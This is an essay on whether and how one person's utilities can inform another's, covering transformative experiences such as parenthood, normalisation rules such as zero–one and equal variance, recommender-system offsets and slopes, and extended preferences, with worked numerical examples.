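| X | 50 | 2 | 52 | 20 | 70 |
| Y | 40 | 8 | 48 | 80 | 120 |

Ana prefers X by 10 points and Ben prefers Y by 6, so X has the higher total. Multiplying Ben's numbers by ten doesn't change his preferences, but it gives Y the higher total. Any factor above 10/6, or about 1.67, has the same effect, and nothing in either person's preferences determines what the factor should be.

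A learning system that trains on raw utilities can have the same problem. If Ana and Ben have identical inputs, a program that minimises squared error will predict their average for each option, just as it predicted the arrest rate for a group of parolees. It will predict 26 for X and 24 for Y with the original numbers, but 35 for X and 60 for Y after the multiplication. More data would not help, because an average over a million people would still depend on each person's choice of unit.

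The zero point does not matter in this example, because adding 100 to both of Ben's numbers raises both totals equally and X stays ahead. It would matter if different people supplied the numbers for X and Y. This would often happen with data on parenthood, where parents report on life with children and other people report on life without them. If every parent added 100 to all their utilities, parenthood would look better by comparison, though no parent would value it more than before.

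Putting everyone's numbers into the same format is not enough either. *Geometry on the Utility Space* (2015) represents each person's utilities for three candidates by numbers that add up to 0 and whose squares add up to 1. One person gets 0.00, 0.71 and −0.71, and another gets 0.57, 0.22 and −0.79. According to the paper, these numbers cannot be compared between people without additional assumptions. They therefore don't show that the second person dislikes the third candidate more, or that replacing the first candidate with the second would help the first person more (0.71) than it would hurt the second (0.35). Anyone who proposes a rule for fixing everyone's unit has to justify such assumptions.

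### When risk is part of the value

So far Ana's utilities have been taken to be correct on her own scale. Randell argues that the standard gamble gets many utilities wrong when the experience is transformative. Her main target is Richard Pettigrew's book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). In it he proposes that a person facing such a choice should weight the utilities of her past, present and possible future selves and add them up. A ranking of outcomes is not enough for this, so he uses gambles to measure how much each self values each outcome. (The selves' scales also have to be comparable, for the same reason as Ana's and Ben's.)

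Pettigrew concedes that people's willingness to take risks does not always match how strongly they want something. A cautious person may refuse to gamble even for something she badly wants. But he thinks the method works well enough most of the time, and Randell agrees about ordinary outcomes.

Mountaineering is her clearest counterexample. She follows Ebert and Robertson, who argue that danger is part of what makes a climb worth doing, because without it climbers would not feel the same achievement and adventure. Climbers value exposing themselves to danger and finding a way through it, although they do not value breaking a leg or losing a friend.

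Randell thinks many transformative experiences resemble this. A new teacher, for example, risks becoming as jaded as some of her colleagues and ceasing to care about the students who drew her to the job. If she still manages to help her students, she can take a pride in her work that would make no sense without that risk.

In the standard gamble, a person compares a gamble with an outcome she is certain to get. A climber who wants to find her utility for reaching the summit of Everest must therefore suppose that she is sure to reach it. But if success is guaranteed, much of the danger is gone, and she is valuing a tamer experience. Randell traces the problem to chance instrumentalism, the assumption that a chance is valuable only because of the good it is a chance of. She rejects it, as Stefánsson and Bradley do. One of her reasons is that someone can be pleased to win a lottery with a worthless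 prize just because winning was so unlikely.

Defenders of the method could include the danger in the outcome, so that the climber values "reaching the summit after a dangerous climb". Pettigrew suggested a similar approach to Randell, in which utilities are assigned to pairs of an act and an outcome. Randell replies that the new description still guarantees that the climber will face certain dangers or overcome them. She also thinks it builds risk into the outcome, which is technically consistent with chance instrumentalism but goes against its spirit.

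Her first answer seems too quick. A climber who is back from Everest can be certain that she reached the top and also know that she might easily have died on the way. Randell accepts that the chance of an outcome can affect its value even after it has happened. But it is hard to imagine offering this outcome in advance, because nobody can promise a climber that she will reach the summit and also leave her in real danger of not reaching it. So the dangerous ascent may well have a utility, but the standard gamble is an awkward way to measure it.

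Another possible defence is that the chooser does not need to gamble, because she could take the utilities from people who have lived through the experience. Their numbers would already reflect how they feel about its risks. Randell replies that these people also need a method for arriving at their numbers. If they use the standard gamble, the problem returns, and if they use something else, those making this defence have to say what it is. Randell considers a method from the philosopher Lara Buchak, which compares differences in value between pairs of outcomes, but it too separates an outcome's utility from the person's attitude to risk. Randell also worries that a chooser who relies on other people's numbers may overlook the risks that would change her, and so be badly prepared for them.

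Randell thinks that dangers to a child can only make parenthood worse. If that is right, Ana's 50 for parenthood may misdescribe even her own preferences, because she may have pictured guaranteed parenthood without those dangers and rated it too high. A better method might correct her number, but if the corrected number were on an interval scale, as utilities from Buchak's method are, Ben would still need two anchors to translate it.

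## Learning your own values from other people's experience

Ben is deciding whether to have a child, so he needs to know where parenthood would fall among his own utilities, not whether it would be as good for him as it is for Ana. Villiger doesn't distinguish between these questions in claiming that other people's utilities are "completely useless" by themselves. Ana's utilities can help Ben place parenthood among his own even if nobody can compare how good it would be for each of them.

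### Two meanings of the same number

The anchors in the translation from Ana's scale to Ben's were a quiet evening at home (20 for her, 2 for him) and a holiday (60 for her, 10 for him). Each was supposed to be worth as much to Ana as to Ben. Suppose nobody knows whether that is true. Ben can instead assume that his tastes are like hers or, more exactly, that outcomes have the same relative spacing on both scales. On Ana's scale, parenthood lies three-quarters of the way from the evening to the holiday. If the same goes for Ben, its utility for him is

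2 + 0.75 × (10 − 2) = 8

This 8 is a prediction of Ben's own utility for parenthood, and it involves no comparison of his well-being with Ana's. The translation also gave 8, but that 8 meant something as good for Ben as parenthood is for Ana.

The two answers differ if Ana gets more out of everything than Ben does. Suppose her evening is as good for her as a 6 on Ben's scale is for him, and her holiday is as good as a 30. With those anchors, her 50 for parenthood becomes 24. That number could help someone decide whether to spend money on Ana or on Ben. But Ben would be wrong to expect 24 from parenthood. If his tastes are like hers, he will like it a little less than a holiday, which is a 10 for him.

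For Ben's purpose, an anchor can be any outcome that he and Ana have both experienced, and most adults have thousands of those in common. Villiger says that anchors seem not to exist, and he may be right about pairs of outcomes that are known to be equally good for two people. Ben needs a reason to think that his tastes and Ana's are similar. A stranger's rating of 50 for parenthood is useless to him on its own, as Villiger says, but it may be quite informative alongside her ratings of a dozen things he knows well.

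### Testing the match with a third outcome

You can't tell from two shared outcomes whether people have similar tastes, because a straight line fits any two points. As long as Ana and Ben both prefer the holiday to the evening, some translation between their scales will match both pairs of numbers exactly.

A third outcome can show that they differ. Ana gives camping 30, which translates to 0.2 × 30 − 2 = 4 for Ben. He has been camping too, so he can give his own value. If he says 4, the assumption has passed one test. It fails if he says 9, because camping would then lie seven-eighths of the way from the evening to the holiday for him, but only a quarter of the way for Ana. He would then have little reason to trust the predicted 8 for parenthood.

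Comparing more shared outcomes makes it less likely that a straight line will fit two people's utilities by luck, and it also indicates how large an error to expect. Suppose Ben compares himself with a parent on ten outcomes, and the best straight line misses his utilities by about one point on average. A prediction for parenthood will probably miss by more than that, because people who agree about holidays can still disagree about children. Ben would do better to include outcomes more related to parenthood, such as looking after a nephew for a week or being responsible for someone who is ill.

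He can't check the prediction for parenthood until he is a parent, but researchers could check the method on other people. They could collect utilities from people without children and predict each person's utility for parenthood from parents with matching tastes. Those who later had children could then report how much they valued parenthood. The results would not cover those who stayed childless, perhaps because they expected to dislike parenthood.

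### Offsets and slopes in recommender systems

Recommender systems have long dealt with a version of this problem. People differ in how high their ratings tend to be and in how widely they spread them across the scale. For example, two hypothetical users, Cleo and Dan, have rated the same three films on a ten-point scale, and Cleo has also rated a fourth.

| Film | Cleo | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 9 |
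| Second | 8 | 7 |
| Third | 6 | 3 |
| Fourth | 7 | ? |

Dan's rating is always twice Cleo's minus 9, so the system would predict that he will give the fourth film a 5. The 2 is a slope and the −9 is an offset, like the 0.2 and the −2 used to convert Ana's numbers to Ben's. Real ratings never fit a line this exactly, so the system looks for the line with the smallest error.

With millions of users, it would be impractical to fit a line for every pair. A simple alternative gives each film a score that is the same for everyone, and gives each user an offset and a slope:

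predicted rating = user's offset + user's slope × film's score

The program adjusts all these numbers together until the predictions are as close as possible to the ratings it has. Many systems fit only the offset, which corrects for generous and strict raters. Others give each film several scores and each user a separate slope for each score, so that one user's ratings can rise with a film's violence while another's fall. The system can then predict Dan's ratings if his tastes are a mixture of patterns it has found in other people's ratings, even if he doesn't resemble any one person.

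Engineers test such a system by hiding some of each user's ratings and checking how well it predicts them, which is the camping test on a large scale. Neither the predictions nor the test requires knowing who enjoys films more. If the program doubled every film's score and halved every user's slope, all its predictions would stay the same. Dan's larger slope might mean that films affect him more strongly than Cleo, or only that he gives low ratings more readily, and the prediction of 5 is equally good in both cases.

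Ratings have their own problems, including Villiger's worry that the steps between them may be uneven. The more important difference between Dan and Ben is that Dan has rated other films, while Ben has never experienced anything much like parenthood.

### When parenthood changes the anchors

Ana gave her numbers as a parent. If parenthood changed how much she values an evening at home or a holiday, Ben, who has no children, may have values closer to the ones she had before.

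Suppose she gave the holiday 80 before her child was born and gives it 60 now, because holidays with a toddler are hard work. Her other numbers are the same as before. Ben should then match his 10 for the holiday with her earlier 80. Parenthood, at 50, is only halfway from 20 to 80, so the prediction for him falls from 8 to 6. The camping test might not reveal the mistake of using 60 if camping with a toddler has become less attractive too.

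Ana's numbers from before the birth would help. But to say that the holiday dropped from 80 to 60, we have to know that her earlier and later numbers are on the same scale, which again takes two anchors, this time within one person's life. Good candidates are outcomes that parenthood is unlikely to affect, perhaps a toothache or a favourite song. If a dozen of them keep their relative spacing, that is some evidence that their values haven't changed, but they might all have come to matter less compared with the child.

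Even with perfect data, Ben would still have to choose between his present values and those he would have as a parent. Pettigrew discusses someone who values time with friends above time with family but would reverse this after adopting a child. With his weighted sum of present and future selves' utilities, the answer depends on the weights. Suppose she now gives adopting 4 and not adopting 6, and as a parent she would give adopting 8. If her present values have weight w and her later ones 1 − w, adopting is worth

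4w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 4w

Not adopting is worth 6, since her values would stay the same. So she should adopt if w is below one half. Pettigrew does not claim to know the right weights. He sees some appeal in giving less weight to future selves whose values are very different, because it would let a left-wing voter discount the views of the right-wing person she may become. But he thinks something has gone wrong if a person decides against adopting merely because a parent's values are very different from her current ones.

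### What testimony can establish

In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) defend learning from other people, though they do not discuss scales. They accept that nobody can know what a radically new experience is like before having it, but they deny that this prevents people from estimating its value. People who have never spent a year in solitary confinement do not know what it is like, but they can be confident that it would be bad for them.

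Their clearest example uses Mary, the scientist from the black-and-white room. A funfair has a "Mystery Closet" that gives visitors an experience almost none of them has had before. Thousands have gone in, all of them say it was very valuable, and entry is free. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but it would obviously be reasonable for her to go in. Dougherty and colleagues report that Paul told them Mary can rationally rely on testimony here, and also when half of the people who try durian quite like it and the other half find it slightly nauseating. Paul thinks the special difficulty arises when people differ widely in how they value an experience.

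The Mystery Closet is also an easy case for measurement. Entry is free and everyone was glad to have gone in, so Mary only needs to know that the experience is better than staying outside, which she can learn from visitors' preferences alone. If entry cost $50, she would need to know how much better. A visitor's rating of 70 wouldn't help without anchors to show what 70 means. It would help to hear that the experience was better than a good concert but not as good as a week by the sea, because that places it between two outcomes Mary might know. People often make such comparisons when they describe their experiences, and the outcomes they mention serve as anchors even without numbers.

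Dougherty and colleagues also discuss two other sources of evidence: behaviour and similarity to familiar experiences. A dog that races along a beach with its tail wagging is plainly having a good time, although no human knows what it is like to be a dog. Mary can learn that Vegemite is intensely salty and savoury, and if she has hated every food of that kind, she probably won't like it. Similarly, a childless kindergarten teacher who loves being around children, and doesn't much mind the unpleasant parts of the job, has some basis for estimating what parenthood would be worth to him.

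Dougherty and colleagues agree with Paul that testimony about parenthood conflicts and that this makes estimation difficult. They compare the problem to a case from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, though everyone knows what toothpaste is like. Some philosophers respond to such cases by using a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Dougherty and colleagues think parenthood is another example of messy evidence, and that the newness of the experience doesn't add to the problem.

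This seems right about the probabilities, but evidence about new experiences is worse in one way than evidence about toothpaste. When parents' testimony conflicts, Ben has to find the parents most like him, using only what he knows about himself before becoming a parent. If parenthood changes people in different ways, two people who matched perfectly beforehand may value it very differently afterwards.

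### Probabilities over possible utilities

Pettigrew proposes a way to use other people's testimony in expected utility calculations. A person who does not know her own utility for an outcome can treat it as an unknown fact about the world, like tomorrow's weather. She lists the utilities the outcome might have, gives each a probability and includes them in the calculation. She can do this without knowing what the experience is like, because the possible utilities are just numbers.

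His example is a bet on a coin toss. Heads wins a person a piece of toast with Vegemite, which she has never tasted, and tails loses her £1. Suppose losing £1 has a utility of −1, and the toast will have a utility of either 3 or −2, depending on whether she likes it (the figures are invented). If she thinks there is a 70% chance that she will like it, the toast has an expected utility of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × (−2) = 1.5. The bet then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.25, so she should take it. If she thinks there is only a 50% chance that she will like the toast, the bet has an expected utility of −0.25 and she should refuse.

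The probabilities can come from other people. Pettigrew imagines surveying a large random sample of a population he belongs to and finding that 70% give parenthood a high utility and 30% a low one. Without other evidence, he might reasonably think it 70% likely that his own would be high. But he would abandon that estimate if he then learned that the people in the sample had drastically different utilities from his in every other area of life. This applies the camping test to a whole group to decide whether it is a suitable reference class.

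The survey leaves open what a "high" utility is, so Villiger's point about scales does matter here. If Ben took his possible utilities from different parents without converting them, the parent who used the biggest numbers could decide the result, just as multiplying one person's numbers by ten reversed the totals for X and Y. He can avoid this and put his possible utilities on a common scale by requiring each possibility to give an evening at home a 2 and a holiday a 10, the values he already knows they have for him.

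Isaacs treats transformative choices as ordinary choices with a lot of uncertainty, and would not require this calculation. As Villiger explains in his 2024 survey, Isaacs thinks a person can rely on her current preferences alone. Ben's preferences can already reflect everything he has heard from parents, however vague, though a good translation might still change them.

### Choosing from one's own perspective

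Paul's main reply is that a choice based on other people's reports is not authentic. She wants people to make such choices by imagining each future from the inside and judging how they would value living it. She thinks relying on a survey is like obeying a moral code they have never adopted as their own, or following a group whose values they don't share. In one of her examples, Anne has always thought that a child would make her miserable, but decides to have one because the evidence indicates that it would maximise her utility. Paul finds this way of deciding bizarre.

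Dougherty and colleagues think Anne has simply changed her mind about what parenthood would be like for her after learning how it went for others. They say a decision can be first-personal because it involves imagining an experience from the inside, or because it aims to satisfy one's own preferences. They find it plausible that authenticity is linked to the second, which still allows Anne to use other people as evidence. Pettigrew similarly argues that someone who consults a survey is trying to find out what her own utilities are, whereas someone who follows a moral code against her own values replaces her utilities with the code's.

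According to Villiger's survey, Paul would object even if a person somehow knew exactly how valuable an outcome would be for her without having imagined it. So Paul's objection does not depend on testimony being inaccurate, and it does not support the claim that other people's utilities are uninformative. Her concern is how people ought to make the most important decisions in their lives, which someone can reasonably care about. But a prospective parent who cares more about the result would still want the best available estimate of its value.

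In his 2026 paper, Villiger adopts Paul's terms for two ways a person may be alienated from such a choice. She is epistemically alienated if the values that guide it are not her own, and metaphysically alienated if she cannot identify with the person she would become. The first charge seems too strong when she has tested for herself how well the other person's values match hers. Ben's own values for the evening, the holiday and camping determine whether he can use Ana's number and how it converts to his scale. Only the position of parenthood among them comes from her. The second charge is harder to answer, because Ben could learn from an accurate number how much he will value being a parent and still not identify with the person he would become.

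### How well strangers' reports predict

*The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009) reports two experiments on whether people predict their own enjoyment better from a description of an event or from another person's reaction to it. In the first experiment, 25 undergraduate women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some had information about the man, including a photograph and a profile, while the others knew only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. In the second, 88 students predicted how they would feel about being evaluated by a peer. In both experiments, those who knew only the other person's reaction made more accurate predictions.

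Participants did not expect this. Three-quarters of the women thought information about the man would have helped them more, and independent judges made the same mistake. In Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), Gilbert concludes more generally that knowing how much someone else enjoyed an experience is better than knowing anything about the experience itself.

Two brief events involving students are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, but they do count against the idea that another person's rating is useless without anchors. The women had no anchors for converting a stranger's rating to their own scale. They took it more or less at face value and still predicted more accurately than women who relied on their own imagination. Students at the same university presumably use a rating scale in similar ways and like similar people, so the rating was roughly right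 without conversion. The reports may also have influenced the dates. A woman who has read that someone else enjoyed a man's company may enjoy it more herself, and her prediction would then be accurate partly because she had read the report.

A single stranger may also be a worse guide than many people combined. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of life stories to a broadly representative sample of Americans and to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This advantage may come partly from picking the life most people prefer. If 70% of people prefer the first life, a system that always picks it agrees with 70% of them, while two people picked at random agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The participants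 were also choosing between lives they had only read about, so their answers show what people expect to value, which Paul thinks they cannot know about parenthood.

The most direct evidence on transformative outcomes is about people's own forecasts. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* (Mathony and Messerli, 2022) starts from an earlier meta-analysis of 84 studies that compared how happy people expected to be after an event with how happy they actually were. It classifies an event as transformative if it was both epistemically and personally transformative, as a serious illness might be, and as familiar if it was neither. It excludes studies that asked about particular emotions instead of happiness and studies that mixed the two kinds of event.

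| | Transformative | Familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 4 | 44 |
| Participants | 926 | 4,104 |
| Average error (Hedges's g) | 0.706 | 0.697 |

Hedges's g is the gap between predicted and reported happiness, measured in standard deviations. Forecasts missed by about 0.7 of a standard deviation for both kinds of event, a medium-sized error by the usual rule of thumb. The difference between the two kinds was not statistically significant, and a further test indicated that it was smaller than 0.24, the smallest effect that Mathony and Messerli considered meaningful. They conclude that the transformative nature of an experience isn't what makes people bad at imagining their future happiness.

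The result is less secure than the number of participants suggests. Only four studies concern transformative events, so one or two more with different results could move the average considerably. The statistical tests also appear to treat each participant as a separate observation, although the errors being compared are study averages, which would make the comparison look more precise than it is. Some of the measured error may also come from how researchers usually ask the questions, an argument made in the earlier meta-analysis. Mathony and Messerli reply that they need only the comparison between the two kinds of event.

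They also concede that they cannot tell how participants made their forecasts. Paul's argument is about imagining an experience from the inside, but someone asked how she would feel after a diagnosis may think of an aunt who had the same illness. If many participants did this, their forecasts about transformative experiences were partly based on testimony, and the study is weaker evidence about imagination than it seems.

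Neither study compares a stranger's report with a person's own forecast for an outcome like parenthood. An experiment could do this with couples expecting their first child. Each person would predict how they will rate their life two years later, and researchers would make a second prediction from the reports of parents who, before having children, had rated the same set of outcomes similarly. If the second prediction were closer to the person's actual rating, it would suggest that other people's reports can help with a choice where Villiger says they cannot.

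## Proposed ways to put everyone on one utility scale

Ben could learn from Ana's utilities without knowing whether anything is as good for him as it is for her. But someone who wants to give one holiday to whichever of them would gain more needs to know how their utilities compare, and so does anyone who adds up the utilities of many people. A developer who pools many people's ratings to train an AI system faces a similar problem. Villiger says that anchors seem not to exist, but economists and philosophers have proposed them since the nineteenth century. Some proposals offer evidence that two people's values correspond. Others stipulate that certain values count as equal, which may be fair or convenient but cannot show that Villiger is wrong about the facts.

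### What different comparisons require

From 1970 onwards the economist Amartya Sen classified interpersonal comparisons by how much people's scales must have in common. His main classes, applied to utilities on interval scales, are these:

| Comparison | What the scales must share | Changes that leave the comparison intact |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Each person multiplies by her own positive number and adds her own constant |
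| Gains: who gains more? | A unit | Everyone multiplies by the same positive number, and each adds her own constant |
| Levels: who is better off? | Matched levels | Everyone replaces each number by the same rule, which keeps their order |
| Gains and levels | A unit and matched levels | Everyone multiplies by the same positive number and adds the same constant |

Greaves and Lederman (2016) give an example of each kind of comparison in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*. To compare levels, they say that each of them is better off than the average slave in ancient Rome. To compare gains and losses, they say that a donor who gives $5 towards mosquito nets loses much less well-being than a child can expect to gain from a net. They think a theory of well-being that denies all such facts is implausible.

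Maximising total utility only requires comparing people's gains, while helping whoever is worst off only requires comparing their levels of utility. Giving extra weight to gains for people who are badly off requires both comparisons. Two anchors at different levels, like those for Ana and Ben, make both possible.

### Worst = 0 and best = 1

The simplest proposal is the zero–one rule, which gives each person's worst outcome a utility of 0 and her best a utility of 1. Bonanno calls the result a normalised utility function:

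new utility = (old utility − worst) / (best − worst)

The rule only subtracts a constant and divides by a positive number, so the new utilities fit the person's preferences as well as the old ones did. Ana's 20 for an evening at home, 50 for parenthood and 60 for a holiday become 0, 0.75 and 1. Two people's best outcomes then serve as one anchor and their worst outcomes as the other, even if the outcomes themselves differ. (Health economists do something similar with death and full health, but they use the same two states for everyone.)

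The best argument for the rule is that it is fair, because nobody gains influence by using bigger numbers. It also needs no information beyond each person's own preferences. Economists call adding up utilities on this scale relative utilitarianism. Axiomatic work on the idea includes *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020), which uses a condition called independence of redundant acts.

The main objection is that the best and worst outcomes may matter far more to one person than to another. Suppose a host is choosing between chicken and prawns for two guests. One slightly prefers prawns and the other is badly allergic to them. If the list contains only these two dishes, the rule gives both preferences a size of 1.

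A longer list would help, because the first guest's mild preference for prawns is tiny compared with their preferences about everything else that could happen to them. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) distinguish narrow rules, which rescale utilities separately for each decision, from broad ones, which rescale them once across all the decisions a person might face. They prefer broad rules, partly because narrow ones can rank options in a cycle. With only two options, a narrow rule makes everyone's preference the same size, so the decision becomes a majority vote. If three friends rank three films as ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

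Broad rules are much harder to use. To apply one to the dinner, the host would need to know where chicken and prawns stand among all the outcomes each guest could ever face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this because they are asking which choice is correct, not how to find it. Someone who wants to predict values from data would need to answer both questions.

### When the zero–one rule is enough

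The rule is easier to justify when it compares several guesses about one person's utilities. Boutilier (2003) considers programs that assign probabilities to several possible sets of utilities for a user. A program can average the expected utility of a decision over these sets, but the result depends on the scale used for each set. Boutilier uses the axioms of decision theory to examine when the average makes sense.

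Averaging utilities across the sets makes sense if all the sets agree on which outcome is best and which is worst, and those two outcomes are worth the same to the user whichever set is correct. Suppose an outcome has a utility of 0.6 in one set and 0.2 in another, and the two sets are equally likely. The average is 0.4, so in terms of the standard gamble, the outcome is as good as a 40% chance of the best outcome and a 60% chance of the worst.

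Parenthood can easily break this condition, because it might turn out better or worse than anything else on the list. Suppose Ben values an evening at 2 and a holiday at 10, as before, and thinks parenthood is equally likely to be worth 50 or −14 to him.

| Outcome | Zero–one if parenthood is good | Zero–one if it is bad | Average | Average on Ben's own scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2 |
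| Holiday | 0.17 | 1 | 0.58 | 10 |
| Parenthood | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 18 |

The zero–one rule ranks the holiday above parenthood, although parenthood has the higher expected utility on Ben's own scale. The rule goes wrong because it sets the gap between an evening and a holiday at 0.17 in one column and 0.33 in the other, while Ben knows the gap is worth the same to him either way. He avoids the mistake by using the evening and the holiday to fix the scale, as before.

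### Equal variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose equalising the variance of people's utilities instead of their range. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. To equalise variance, they subtract a person's mean utility from each of her utilities and divide the result by her standard deviation, which gives z-scores.

Most of their paper applies the same mathematics to moral theories instead of people, for someone who is unsure which theory is true and wants to weigh them against each other. In one example, Sophie could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% confidence in an absolutist theory that forbids all lying. Under the zero–one rule, a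 lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so she should tell the truth and let her family die. This would be true even if her confidence in absolutism were 0.000001%.

The zero–one rule has this effect because it ignores everything between the extremes. Similarly, a person who finds almost every outcome either fine or intolerable would get her way in most everyday choices over someone who reserves extreme values for very rare outcomes. Equal variance reduces this advantage because utilities that cluster at the two ends have a large variance for their range.

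Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give two formal arguments, both based on a principle of "equal say". The first starts from someone who is indifferent between all outcomes and so has no influence on the total. They measure a person's say by how far her utilities are from indifference. If Ben gives four outcomes 1, 10, 5 and 0, the nearest indifferent person gives all of them 4. The ordinary straight-line distance between them is

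√(3² + 6² + 1² + 4²) = √62 ≈ 7.9

For a fixed number of outcomes, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distances mean equal variances. If distance is defined as the largest single difference, the argument supports the zero–one rule instead. If distance is defined as the sum of the differences, the argument supports equalising the average distance from the median.

Their other argument concerns how much a person would gain, by her own values, if her utilities counted for slightly more in the decision. They prove that equal variance is the only method that equalises this gain when it is measured on the scale the method itself produces. If only the chance of changing the decision matters, and not the size of the gain, the argument leads to a different rule that equalises the average gap between two outcomes.

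### The rules disagree

Suppose Ana and Ben have these utilities for four outcomes, but can choose only between X and Y.

| | X | Y | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Both ranges are 10, so the zero–one rule divides all the numbers by 10. X gets 1 from Ana and 0.1 from Ben, for a total of 1.1. Y gets 0 from Ana and 1 from Ben, for a total of 1, so X is ahead.

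For equal variance, Ana's mean is 5 and her variance is (25 + 25 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 25, so her standard deviation is 5. Ben's mean is 4 and his variance is (9 + 36 + 1 + 16) / 4 = 15.5, so his standard deviation is about 3.94. The totals are

X: (10 − 5) / 5 + (1 − 4) / 3.94 = 1 − 0.76 = 0.24

Y: (0 − 5) / 5 + (10 − 4) / 3.94 = −1 + 1.52 = 0.52

Now Y is ahead. Ana gains 10 of her points from X, and Ben gains 9 of his from Y, so the ranking depends on how many of Ana's points one of Ben's is worth. If it is worth more than 10/9, or about 1.11, Y ranks higher. Each rule effectively sets this number, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss six such rules.

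| What the rule makes equal | Ben's point in Ana's points | Ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus mean | 0.83 | X |
| Best minus worst (zero–one) | 1.00 | X |
| Average gap between two outcomes | 1.18 | Y |
| Mean minus worst | 1.25 | Y |
| Variance | 1.27 | Y |
| Average distance from the median | 1.43 | Y |

The results also depend on outcomes that nobody can choose. If the list had a fifth outcome that Ana valued at −10 and Ben at 5, her range would double and the zero–one rule would put Y ahead. Equal variance is sensitive to how finely the list divides outcomes. If the list had two more outcomes that both people valued as they value Y, one of Ben's points would be worth 1.10 of Ana's and X would win.

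People can also gain by lying. If Ana claimed that Z and W are each worth 5 to her, her standard deviation would fall to about 3.54, her gain from X would rise from 2 standard deviations to 2.83, and X would beat Y under equal variance. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by a collaborator on the variance work, every normalisation has both problems unless it lets one person decide everything or sometimes picks an option that is worse for everyone. The post also says that the search for a principled way to rescale each person's utilities separately has, in a certain sense, failed.

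Sen suggested that rough comparisons may often be enough. We don't need an exact common unit to deny that the Emperor Nero gained more from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. If we had good reason to think that one of Ben's points is worth between 0.5 and 1 of Ana's, X would be the better choice whatever the exact figure. If the range were 0.8 to 1.4, we couldn't tell which choice was better.

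None of the six rules provides such a reason. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that someone could use a rule as a claim about how utilities really compare, as a fair way to combine them even if they really compare differently, or as a way to reach a decision when there is no fact about how they compare. They leave open which use is right, and disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on real comparisons. It is hard to see why it would, since a person's variance measures how spread out her utilities are on her own scale, and someone who feels everything twice as strongly could have the same z-scores.

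Treated as stipulations, some rules can still be better than others. *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* (2006) proposes two requirements for a public standard of welfare in a society whose members disagree about what a good life is. As far as is reasonable, each person should recognise in the standard the things she wants and the importance she gives them, and the standard should not favour anyone's conception of welfare over anyone else's. The zero–one rule and equal variance both meet these requirements fairly well because they start from each person's own preferences.

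### Just-noticeable differences

Another proposal uses the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change a person can detect, as its unit. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed treating every just-perceivable increase in pleasure as equal, whoever feels it. To compare Ana and Ben this way, a researcher would look for a series of outcomes from Y to X, each only just noticeably better for Ana than the one before, and count the steps. The researcher would then do the same for Ben from X to Y. If Ana's series had 50 steps and Ben's had 20, X would be better overall.

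The number of steps does not change when someone adds an irrelevant outcome to the list, whereas the list's range and variance can. It is also a fact about the person that an experiment could in principle discover. In practice, people answer inconsistently when two outcomes are close, so the researcher has to decide how often someone must notice a difference for it to count.

Noticing a difference is not the same as caring about it. A wine taster may detect 30 steps between two bottles where a novice detects three, but the taster does not necessarily gain ten times as much from the better bottle. Counting steps would favour people with sharp senses or a habit of introspection. An experiment could establish how many steps each person notices, but we would still have to stipulate that all steps are equally valuable. And since the steps provide only a unit, we could use them to compare how much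 people gain but not how well off they are.

### Imagining oneself in another person's place

The economist John Harsanyi based a method on how people often compare their friends' lives, which is by imagining living them. A spectator imagines having Ana's circumstances, upbringing and tastes in outcome X, then having Ben's in outcome Y, and asks which she would prefer. Economists call such preferences extended preferences because they rank combinations of a person and an outcome. If the spectator can also rank gambles over these combinations, a standard gamble puts them all on one utility scale, which supplies the missing anchors.

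Suppose the spectator gives being Ana in X a utility of 1 and being Ana in Y a utility of 0. She finds being Ben in Y as good as an 80% chance of being Ana in X and a 20% chance of being Ana in Y, so its utility is 0.8. She finds being Ben in X as good as the same gamble with the chances swapped, so its utility is 0.2. Ben then gains 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from Y, and Ana gains 1 from X, so X is better overall. The spectator has respected both people's preferences, because she ranks X higher for Ana and Y higher for Ben.

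Harsanyi assumed that all spectators would have the same extended preferences. If they don't, another spectator could respect Ana's and Ben's own preferences just as well but find Ben's gain twice as large as Ana's. Adler's *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (2014) drops this assumption and bases comparisons on many spectators whose rankings may differ.

He also sees two problems with the exchange of places. Some of a person's attributes may be essential to who she is, so a spectator who lacks them cannot acquire them and remain herself. On some views, for example, nobody could have had different biological parents. A spectator may also prefer one life for reasons unrelated to how good it is for the person living it, perhaps because she admires it morally. Adler therefore replaces empathy with sympathy. His spectator considers which outcomes she would prefer out of care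 and concern for Ana, rather than imagining becoming Ana, and combines these preferences with her judgements about well-being.

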